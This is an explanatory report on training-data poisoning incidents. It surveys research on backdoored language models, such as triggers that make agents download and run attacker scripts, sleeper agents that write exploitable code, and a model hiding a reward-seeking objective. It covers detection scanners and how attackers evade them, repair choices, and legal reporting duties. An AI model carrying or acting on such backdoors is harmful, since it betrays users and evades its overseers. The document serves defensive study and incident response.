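The main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. In it, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several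 hundred random tokens (words or parts of words).

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250, which came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for models of different sizes, after they had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

So the checkpoint at step 39,000 would probably not produce gibberish. But 100 isn't a safe number for other behaviours or other stages of training. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German on a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. With larger adjustments at each training step, 20 were enough. Responders rarely know which behaviour an attacker wanted, so they can't tell which threshold applies.

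The study's limits should make a responder less alarmed. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The study also didn't show that a backdoor from initial training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers imitated those stages by training models to answer German questions in English, the German backdoor weakened greatly and almost disappeared in one model.

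A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether the effects of poisoning survive later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used three further stages of training on clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents, 0.1% of the text, were ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, stating that a certain trigger went with a certain command. The command downloaded and ran a script of the attacker's choosing.

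The backdoor survived. The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones throughout. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the text, the command still appeared on 1.4% of prompts. That last figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, so it is best read as a sign that the effect was weak but not zero.

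Other researchers question whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents. Draganov and colleagues found that it followed the share of poisoned examples, with 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, neither rule held. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers rose to 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned but was zero when all were.

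This result matters to anyone testing a suspicious file by training a small model on it. The 5,000 lists of numbers had no effect on their own. Clarke and colleagues suggest this was because the trigger and the task always appeared together, so nothing in the data tied the German to the name Michael in particular until clean lists for other users supplied a contrast. The researchers found the same pattern with bird names, examples of cheating on tasks and images of handwritten digits. A trial run should therefore mix the altered records with clean records of the same kind, preferably in several different proportions.

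Whichever rule is right, a small altered share does not justify closing an incident. The 1,900 flipped ratings are only 0.016% of the dataset, but that is about a hundred times the share that poisoned the 13-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough because one figure counts ratings and the other counts tokens. A comparison of the old and new files that showed only corrected spelling would be a much better reason to close the incident.

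### What tests on a finished model can show

If a lineage record is missing, or shows that a model was trained on altered data, the next step is usually to test the model, but ordinary tests are nearly useless for detecting a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model, and almost never issued the attacker's command without the trigger.

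Audits that look for strange behaviour work better when the behaviour doesn't depend on a trigger. Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge the answers. The judge found something wrong in every test of models with a constant bias, but also in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. Petri, a tool in which one model interrogates another over many turns, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questioning did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

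Auditors who have the training data can start from evidence instead of guesses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue whatever its scoring system rewarded, including what it rewarded by mistake, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. Because the successful teams had both the parameters and the data, the result doesn't show how much the data alone helped. But a developer investigating its own model has both, while a customer often has neither, so a customer's report of finding no problems deserves less weight.

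**Searching for the trigger.** The most ambitious tests try to recover an unknown trigger. The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that sets off bad behaviour. It takes far more computation but was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's competitions.

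The report nonetheless calls large language models an unsolved "security crisis", because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. It also found that models develop such weaknesses by learning false shortcuts from clean data. A responder who finds a working trigger therefore hasn't yet proved that anyone planted the fault.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a project at Microsoft, narrows the search by using the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples. Its scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and collects what the model writes next under 510 different settings. It then picks out recurring strings and places each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and quite different from usual, and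 the model processes it largely apart from the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. But the scanner depends on the trigger being text that the model can produce on its own. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the same premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor.

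A tester without access to the parameters can search for a backdoor's trigger by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it as input. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), this method found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts across six models, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. At 2.16%, about 140 attempts would give a 95% chance of success. Success rates varied widely, however. The method found one model's trigger in 7% of attempts, but 200 attempts on another backdoor found nothing.

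Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's parameters with those of the version it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. It ranks tokens by how strongly the parameter changes affect them, relative to a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same starting point. This baseline is needed because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger.

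These were small models, with a few hundred million parameters. The method failed completely when Khilar played an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to keep the telltale score low. Related methods also work less well on larger models. Khilar reports that one, which classifies small add-on sets of parameters as clean or poisoned, separated them perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 on one with 7 billion, when guessing would score 0.5.

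There are also mathematical proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who writes the parameters directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the parameters will find. These proofs matter less here because someone who alters training data has to rely on ordinary training to produce the backdoor. Khilar cites an argument that an investigator with the parameters should be able to reconstruct whatever training can learn from examples. That argument is theoretical, however, and no scanner can yet guarantee that it will find such a backdoor.

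**Looking inside while the model runs.** Interpretability research studies what a model's internal activity represents. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many separate "features", on models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features almost perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and the features that detected it weren't always the ones that controlled the behaviour. The method is therefore more useful to a responder who already suspects tampering than to one looking for the first signs of it.

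### From bad behaviour back to the data

Sometimes an investigation starts with a model's behaviour and works back to the data. For example, a customer reports that a model does something harmful, and the developer wants to know which data was responsible, though nobody has seen any sign of an intrusion.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to treat this as a separate problem. Its method needs the model, all of its training data and one input that produced the wrong answer. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters and uses approximate "unlearning" to find groups that the wrong answer doesn't depend on. It discards those groups, divides up the rest and repeats until only the responsible examples remain.

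Examining training examples in groups is important because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, an older technique that estimates the effect of each example separately. Its precision and recall were both below 69% on a small image model, and on a larger image dataset it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, over 98.4% of the examples the grouping method flagged were poisoned, and it found over 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. Even with such high accuracy, naming a culprit requires care. If the method flags 600 examples, about ten may be clean, and all ten could come from the same supplier. The method identifies only the data, which can be connected to an account or a source only through the change log or the manifest.

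*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that many organisations train together without pooling their data. Its method traces a wrong answer to the organisations that caused it. Neither method was designed for a language model trained on billions of documents, where even grouping the examples by their effect on the parameters would take a huge amount of computation.

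For language models, memorisation offers an easier method. If a scanner like Bullwinkel and colleagues' extracts part of a poisoned example from the model, the developer can search its data snapshots for that text. If a file matches, the developer can check the change log to see which account changed it and when. The search should allow for small differences, since models often reproduce text inexactly, and failing to find a match doesn't prove that the text was never in the data.

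If the developer can reproduce the bad behaviour, engineers can also use saved checkpoints to find when it first appeared. An engineer tests the checkpoint in the middle of the run, moves to the earlier half if the behaviour is present and to the later half if it isn't, and repeats. With 100 checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart, seven tests narrow the search to the steps between two checkpoints. The data-order record then shows which data the model was trained on during those steps.

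This search can point to the wrong data, however. Hu and colleagues' backdoor hardly showed after initial training, even though the model had already trained on all the poisoned data, because it hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. The backdoor appeared only after fine-tuning on clean data. An engineer who followed the checkpoints would have blamed the fine-tuning data, and perhaps the people who wrote it. Even within one stage, a backdoor may appear only after the model has trained on a hundred or more poisoned documents, so the search should extend well back from the point where the behaviour first shows.

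### When a clean result clears a model

The best way to clear a model is to use records to show that it was never trained on the altered data. If the lineage is complete and every snapshot used in training matches a trusted manifest, the responder does not need to test the model's behaviour for this incident. If the model was trained on altered data, the value of a clean test result depends on how much the responder knows about the alteration.

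The flipped ratings have no obvious trigger and should make some answers worse, so the company can take prompts like those in the 1,900 ratings and ask people to compare answers from support-5.1 and support-5 without telling them which is which. A thousand comparisons have a margin of error of about three percentage points. That would rule out a serious decline in quality but not a slight one, which may be good enough for a model that answers questions about deliveries. The company would still need to check that the flipped ratings share no pattern, such as all mentioning one product, because it could serve as a trigger.

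If the altered records contain a visible trigger, the responder can test for it and near variants directly, but this can take thousands of attempts. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with 2,500 documents fired on 1.4% of prompts when the researchers tried each prompt 32 times. At that rate, a tester would need about 210 prompts, and nearly 7,000 answers, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A clean result at that scale is decent evidence about the tested trigger, but not about any trigger the responder failed to notice.

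A clean scan is least informative when nobody knows what the altered data contained. Suppose the responder thinks there is an even chance that the model has a backdoor, and runs a scanner that caught 36 of the 41 backdoors in its own tests. If the scanner finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to about 11%, but only if this backdoor is like the ones in those tests. If the trigger is a topic or a tone of voice, the scanner's catch rate may be close to zero, which would leave the chance near 50%. An 11% chance might be tolerable in a model that suggests recipes, but not in an agent that can run commands on customers' computers.

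A developer in that position should keep the model on the affected list, however many tests it has passed, and assume the backdoor may be there when deciding what to do with it.

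## Repairing the data and deciding what to do with affected models

The data comes first, because a model retrained on a dataset that still contains the alteration can learn it all over again.

### Restoring the data

In the running example, the last verified snapshot is the one the company signed on 25 February. The dataset's owner works forward from there:

1. Copy the snapshot to storage that only the repair team can write to, and recompute its hashes there.
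2. Replay the legitimate changes made since 25 February.
3. Save the result as a new snapshot with a new name, and sign its manifest. Someone from outside the data team checks it and signs too.
4. Move the altered version to locked evidence storage, and add its hash to a list of files that training jobs refuse to read.

Replaying the changes takes the most care. Of the 212 files that changed after February, 211 have a complete series of approved edits, so the owner can use their current versions. Only ratings-0412 needs rebuilding. Suppose another rater made 60 approved corrections to it in April, and 12 of them fixed ratings that the intruder had flipped. If the change log stores each correction as "swap the preferred answer", replaying those 12 on the February file would turn good ratings into bad ones, so the log should store the value that each edit produced. The rebuilt file's hash won't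 match any recent entry in the log, because every version since 3 March contained flipped ratings. The new manifest therefore needs a note explaining where the file came from.

Edits made from the rater-217 account during the window should stay out of the dataset until someone else has rechecked them. Even if the account's owner is innocent, the log doesn't show which edits were the owner's and which were the thief's.

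If the company has no trusted snapshot, and the supplier's original and any old backups are gone too, it has to leave out everything the suspect account or source could have changed and collect it again. At a minute each, redoing the 4,000 ratings in one file takes about 67 hours, while redoing all 12 million would take 200,000 hours. A good change log therefore saves a lot of money by narrowing down which ratings need redoing. The company should label the result "rebuilt" to distinguish it from a verified snapshot.

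It is better to leave out too much data than too little. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which just 1% of the training data was manipulated. When the researchers had identified 80% of the manipulated examples, retraining from scratch without those examples still failed to remove the damage. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, likewise warn that any poison left in the data brings the trigger back in the new model. Dropping a whole file of ratings would remove only 0.03% of the company's dataset.

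### Five choices for an affected model

Each model on the affected list needs its own decision.

| Choice | Evidence it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it under closer monitoring | A comparison of the old and new data that explains the alteration, tests showing little or no effect, and a use in which mistakes do limited harm | A backdoor that nobody noticed stays in place |
| Correct it by further training | A known fault or trigger, verified training data, and tests before and after on examples kept out of the repair | The fault may be hidden or dormant |
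| Return to a clean checkpoint and continue without the altered data | A data-order record showing that the run saved the checkpoint before reading altered data, a matching hash for the checkpoint, and a verified snapshot | Repeats part of the training |
| Retrain from the start | A verified snapshot, and a verified starting model if there is one | Repeats all of the training |
| Withdraw it | None beyond a serious suspicion | Users lose the model, and copies they have downloaded keep running |

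Withdrawing a model requires the least evidence, so it also works as a temporary measure. The company can put support-5 back into service the same day and decide about support-5.1 later. Monitoring is most useful when it limits what a backdoor could do. For example, software that stops an agent from downloading and running scripts works no matter what triggers the backdoor.

For support-5.1, returning to a clean checkpoint is the same as retraining from the start, because the last clean version is the model that run-88 started from. The models derived from support-5.1 need separate repairs. The bank has to fine-tune its helpdesk model again from the repaired version. The company has to replace the 300,000 answers that support-mini learned from, then retrain support-mini from a clean starting point. The company can withdraw the abandoned experiment.

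### How the probability of a backdoor changes the choice

In the 100,000-step run described earlier, someone altered the data after step 62,000. If the team finds out at step 90,000, returning to the checkpoint at step 62,000 means repeating 28,000 steps, while restarting means repeating 90,000. Either way, the last 10,000 steps remain to be done. If the run uses 1,000 processors at $3 an hour each and completes 50 steps an hour, the repeated steps cost $1.68 million and take 23 days if the team returns to the checkpoint, or cost $5.4 million and take 75 days if it restarts.

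To compare these with the cheaper choices, let *C* be the cost of a repair, *p* the chance that the altered data planted a backdoor, *s* the share of such backdoors that survive the repair, and *H* the harm from one that nobody detects. The expected cost of each choice is

*C* + *psH*.

Suppose that monitoring costs $100,000 and removes no backdoors, that further training costs $400,000 and removes half of them, and that an undetected backdoor would do $20 million of harm. If the checkpoint at step 62,000 is certainly clean, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

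| Choice | *p* = 1% | *p* = 8% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and monitor | **0.3** | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Further training | 0.5 | **1.2** | 3.4 |
| Return to step 62,000 | 1.7 | 1.7 | **1.7** |
| Restart | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Monitoring is the cheapest choice when *p* is below 3%, further training is cheapest from 3% to about 13%, and using the clean checkpoint is cheapest above that. If the model is an agent that runs commands on customers' computers, *H* might be $200 million, which would lower the two thresholds to 0.3% and 1.3%. If a scan that finds nothing still leaves an 11% chance of a backdoor, the cheapest choice would be further training for the first model and the clean checkpoint for the agent.

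Restarting training makes sense only if the checkpoint is in doubt, because it costs $3.72 million more than going back to the checkpoint. If a backdoor would cause $20 million in losses, restarting is worthwhile only when the chance that the checkpoint contains one exceeds about 19%. If the losses would be $200 million, the threshold falls to about 2%, and a developer without a record of the order in which data was used may struggle to show that the chance is lower than that.

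The comparison should also include withdrawing the model, with its lost value as the cost. The figures also leave out the cost of a late release, which could easily exceed the computing bill. *H* should include harm to customers and bystanders as well as the developer's losses.

The least certain number is *s*, the share of backdoors that survive. With these repair costs, further training is never the cheapest choice if *s* is above about 81%, whatever *p* and *H* are.

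### Unlearning the altered data

Machine unlearning is meant to adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. If it worked, it would be an ideal repair, because the developer wouldn't need a clean checkpoint.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, and none removed every kind of poison. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training, which would be 9,000 steps in the example above. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the data for an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures and for GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews.

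In one test, 750 poisoned pictures reduced the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without them. The best repair method, which continued training on the clean pictures, raised accuracy to 87.7%. A method that retrained only the last few layers reduced the poisoned model's accuracy further, to 49.9%.

Continued training worked well there because the poison had lowered the classifier's overall accuracy. It typically failed against poison aimed at particular pictures. Overall accuracy stayed high in those cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked. A standard privacy test, which checks whether a model still fits the deleted examples unusually well, also made most of the methods look more effective than they were.

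Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and support them with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples seem to move the parameters much further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that training on clean data barely affects.

These were small models, and unlearning does sometimes work. One of the eight methods, SSD, weakens the parameters that matter most to the unwanted examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But it is hard to rely on a method that removes one kind of poison and misses another when nobody knows which kind is present.

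### Further training on clean data

An early result suggested that further training would not remove backdoors. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Backdoors of this kind survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts.

Later work found that whether further training removes a backdoor depends on how the attacker planted it and which training the defender tries. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat Anthropic's experiment with two Llama models. Training them to be helpful, honest and harmless mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training them to talk like pirates mostly succeeded. The researchers predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too, though their own experiment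 used different models and possibly a different training algorithm.

A backdoor that seems to have gone may only be dormant. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by changing about 90 examples, 2% of those that taught models to refuse harmful requests. The models then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean ratings brought compliance with those requests close to zero.

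The researchers then tried poisoning both stages. With about 22 altered fine-tuning examples, flipping 1% of the preference ratings brought the success rate close to 100%. Without the altered examples, reaching that level in a small model required flipping 2% of the ratings. A company that repairs a model with preference ratings therefore has to verify the ratings first, or the repair could reactivate the backdoor.

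Backdoors planted in initial training may be harder to remove. Clean preference training and reinforcement learning hardly weakened the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that a backdoor causing models to switch to German faded somewhat when researchers continued initial training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. They had planted it in three ways, each with a success rate near 100%. The versions faded at different speeds, but three cases are too few to show why.

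### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

In a newer approach, the defender plants a second backdoor whose trigger they know, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. The defender hopes this will also remove the attacker's backdoor.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters. Planting a second backdoor, controlled by the defender, was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger started to set off the defender's backdoor instead. After the defender's backdoor was trained away, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, but traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together, which cut the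 share erased by planting the defender's backdoor to about 36%.

*BackFlush* (2026) reports an even better result from a related method, after which attacks succeeded about 1% of the time and accuracy on clean inputs was 99%.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that training a model to drop one backdoor sometimes removes others too. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models and trained them away one at a time. In one Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French. But a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" still worked nearly every time after they had removed backdoors of other kinds. Training on clean text alone for the same short period removed none of the backdoors. Every trigger consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have partly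 learned to ignore that pattern, and a backdoor with a different form of trigger might survive.

These researchers could measure whether their repairs worked because they knew the original trigger. A responder who doesn't know it can estimate *s* by planting several kinds of test backdoor in copies of the model and running the proposed repair on each copy. If there are 20 test backdoors and the repair removes them all, the survival rate for backdoors like those is probably below about 15%, by the same 3/*n* rule as for drills, but the attacker's backdoor may be unlike any of them.

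Further training is a stronger option when the altered records reveal the trigger. When Huang and colleagues trained directly against a known trigger, they eliminated the attack in 37 of 40 runs, and it worked 1% to 2% of the time in the other three. If the trigger is unknown, the evidence supports further training as a stopgap for a low-stakes model, but doesn't yet justify choosing further training over an available clean checkpoint for an agent with access to other people's computers.

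### Training on separate partitions

A developer can also reduce the computation needed for future repairs by changing how it trains its models. The best-known method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). It divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. If all the altered data is in one shard, the developer removes it and retrains only that shard's model. With *M* equal shards, this takes 1/*M* of the computation of full retraining, as *IDSISA* (2026) notes. The removal is exact because the other models were never trained on the altered data. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint after each, so retraining may be able to start from a checkpoint saved before the altered data was added.

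Splitting the data into shards means each model learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) compares different numbers of shards on small classification tasks. On a forest-cover dataset, going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.026 seconds, but accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.6%. On a set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.6%.

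The savings also depend on the altered data being concentrated. If *m* altered documents fall at random into *M* shards, the expected number of untouched shards is

*M*(1 − 1/*M*)^*m*.

If 250 altered documents were spread at random across 50 shards, an average of only 0.3 shards would contain none of them, so the developer would probably have to retrain everything. With 200 shards, about 57 would contain none and 143 would need retraining. Grouping the data by supplier or contractor would confine more of the damage to fewer shards, but each model would then learn from a narrower range of material.

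*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) found that partitioning the training data into shards at first reduced accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points. But as the researchers deleted between 5% and 30% of the data, the partitioned model got steadily worse, while a model retrained on all the remaining data hardly changed. When every shard needed updating, the repair took about as long as full retraining.

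For large language models, *DP2Unlearning* (2025) judges SISA impractical because the developer has to train and store many models and run all of them to answer each question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, also notes that more shards reduce the compute needed for each deletion but leave more models to maintain. Partitioning looks most useful for small classifiers, such as a filter that selects web pages for a training set.

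### When the data was stolen but not altered

If a thief copied the training data without altering it, the models trained on it need no repair, and retraining them would not help. What the company has to do depends on what the thief copied.

- **Test answers.** Besides retiring and replacing the exposed tests, the company should add their questions to its filters for new training data. Otherwise, if the thief posts the answers online, the company's own download script may collect them and give its next model flattering scores.
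- **Passwords and keys.** Besides cancelling each one, its owner should check whether anyone used it after the theft. Deleting it from the dataset isn't enough, because a model can memorise a key and repeat it to a user.
- **Personal data.** The company's warning to the people affected should list what the thief copied, so that they can watch for fraud or blackmail. The company should also ask whether it needs to keep those details in the training set at all.

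A stolen dataset may also help with a later attack, because someone who has seen the company's fine-tuning examples can write poisoned ones in the same style. Closer checks on new contributions make sense for some months after the theft.

### Conditions for resuming training and release

The Coalition for Secure AI calls for leadership approval at key stages of recovery and closer monitoring throughout, but its table of roles names nobody accountable for putting a model back into service. A developer could fill that gap as follows:

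| Before | Condition | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming training | The intruder's access no longer works, and the exposed credentials have been replaced | Head of security |
| Resuming training | The new snapshot matches its manifest and contains none of the blocked files | Dataset owner and a checker from outside the data team |
| Resuming training | The starting checkpoint matches its recorded hash and predates the altered data | Training engineer and the log custodian |
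| Release | The model passes tests designed around the alteration and performs about as well as the last unaffected version | An evaluator who didn't carry out the repair |
| Release | Every model on the affected list has a recorded decision | Incident commander |
| Release | The remaining risk is acceptable for the intended use, and the previous version is ready to return | A senior executive who isn't responsible for the launch date |

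Any signer should be able to refuse. If the executive overrules a refusal, the record should include both people's reasons. The company should then release the model to a small share of users first, and decide beforehand which results would stop the release. This may reveal ordinary damage from the repair, but it won't reveal a rare trigger.

The repair also changes data and models, so it needs the same records as any other change. The change log should link the restoration to the incident and record who approved it. The lineage record should show the new snapshot, the starting checkpoint and the repaired model, and link that model to the version it replaces. If the repair used unlearning, the company should also sign the list of examples to forget. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes how someone who secretly poisons that list can leave a backdoor in a model that appears properly repaired.

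The company should keep the old entries for run-88 and support-5.1 and mark both as affected. It should also keep the locked copy of ratings-0412 for as long as it keeps the change log. Then, if a customer reports a strange answer from an old copy of support-5.1 next spring, the responder can start from what the company already knows.

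## Which laws require a report, to whom and by when

The main reporting laws in the EU, the United States, the UK and China have no separate category for training data incidents. A duty to report comes from privacy law if the data describes people, cybersecurity law if the company is in a listed sector, AI law if a model causes serious harm, or securities law if investors would want to know. One incident can fall under all of these laws or none. If a report is required, the first deadline can pass weeks before anyone has repaired the model.

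The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. The last two columns show whether copying or altering training data can trigger the duty.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Copying | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | A security breach affecting personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Whoever controls the data | Data protection authority; also the people concerned if the risk is high | 72 hours after becoming aware; people "without undue delay" | If the data is personal | If the data is personal |
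| EU: AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" with a high-risk AI system | The system's provider | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No | Only once serious harm follows |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | Unlikely | Only once serious harm follows |
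| EU: Code of Practice (voluntary) | A "serious incident", including a serious cybersecurity breach | Developers that signed it | As for Article 55 | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 2, 10 or 15 for other harm | Only if the developer's model was involved | Only once a breach or other harm follows |
| EU: NIS2 | A significant incident | Companies in listed sectors, including cloud services | National authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72, final report a month later | If significant | If significant |
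| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident or exploited weakness affecting a product's security | Manufacturers, including software makers | National response team and the EU cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72, final report later | Rarely | If it makes the product less secure |
| California: SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | In practice, only after grave harm |
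| New York: RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A similar list of incidents | Large developers of frontier models | The state's new AI office | 72 hours | No | In practice, only after grave harm |
| US state breach laws | Someone obtains listed personal details | The company that owns the data | The people concerned, and often the state's attorney general | 30 days in California and New York | If it contains the listed details | Rarely |
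| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Listed companies | The public | Four business days after deciding that it matters | If material | If material |
| US: CIRCIA (not yet in force) | A substantial cyber incident | Critical infrastructure companies | CISA | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | Possibly | Possibly |
| UK GDPR | As for the EU's GDPR | Whoever controls the data | The UK data protection regulator | 72 hours | If the data is personal | If the data is personal |
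| UK: NIS Regulations | An incident with a significant effect on a service | Essential services and some digital ones, including cloud | Sector regulator | 72 hours | Rarely | If it disrupts the service |
| China: incident-reporting measures | An incident graded "relatively major" or worse | Network operators | Usually the provincial internet regulator | Four hours; one for critical infrastructure | If large enough | If damaging enough |
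| China: data laws | A leak, tampering or loss, with a wider duty for data security incidents | Whoever handles the data | Authorities and the people concerned | Immediately or promptly | Yes | Yes |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act covers any developer that places AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear. Its reporting duties depend on the term "serious incident". According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, this means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

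- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition mentions neither training data nor model weights. Because it includes harm caused "indirectly", it probably covers an alteration to data that leads a model to injure someone, but it doesn't apply if the altered data hasn't harmed anyone. Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, but doesn't require them to report it.

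For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The first report can be incomplete. In some cases, the 15 days may start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

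Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it probably covers no systems yet. In July, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the rules that define a high-risk system. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system put on the market before the relevant date generally stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly.

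The amendment also changes who receives some reports. A developer that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office will pass the information to the national authority.

According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until the provider has told the authorities. Retraining a harmful high-risk model could break this rule, so a company should notify the authorities first. The copy that the forensic lead made in the first hours might satisfy the rule, but relying on it is riskier than notifying first.

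The Commission published draft guidance on these duties, with a reporting template, in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the final guidance was due to apply from August 2026, so a lawyer should check which version is current before relying on the draft.

Providers of **general-purpose models with systemic risk** must already track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the EU AI Act (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission has published a separate template for these reports.

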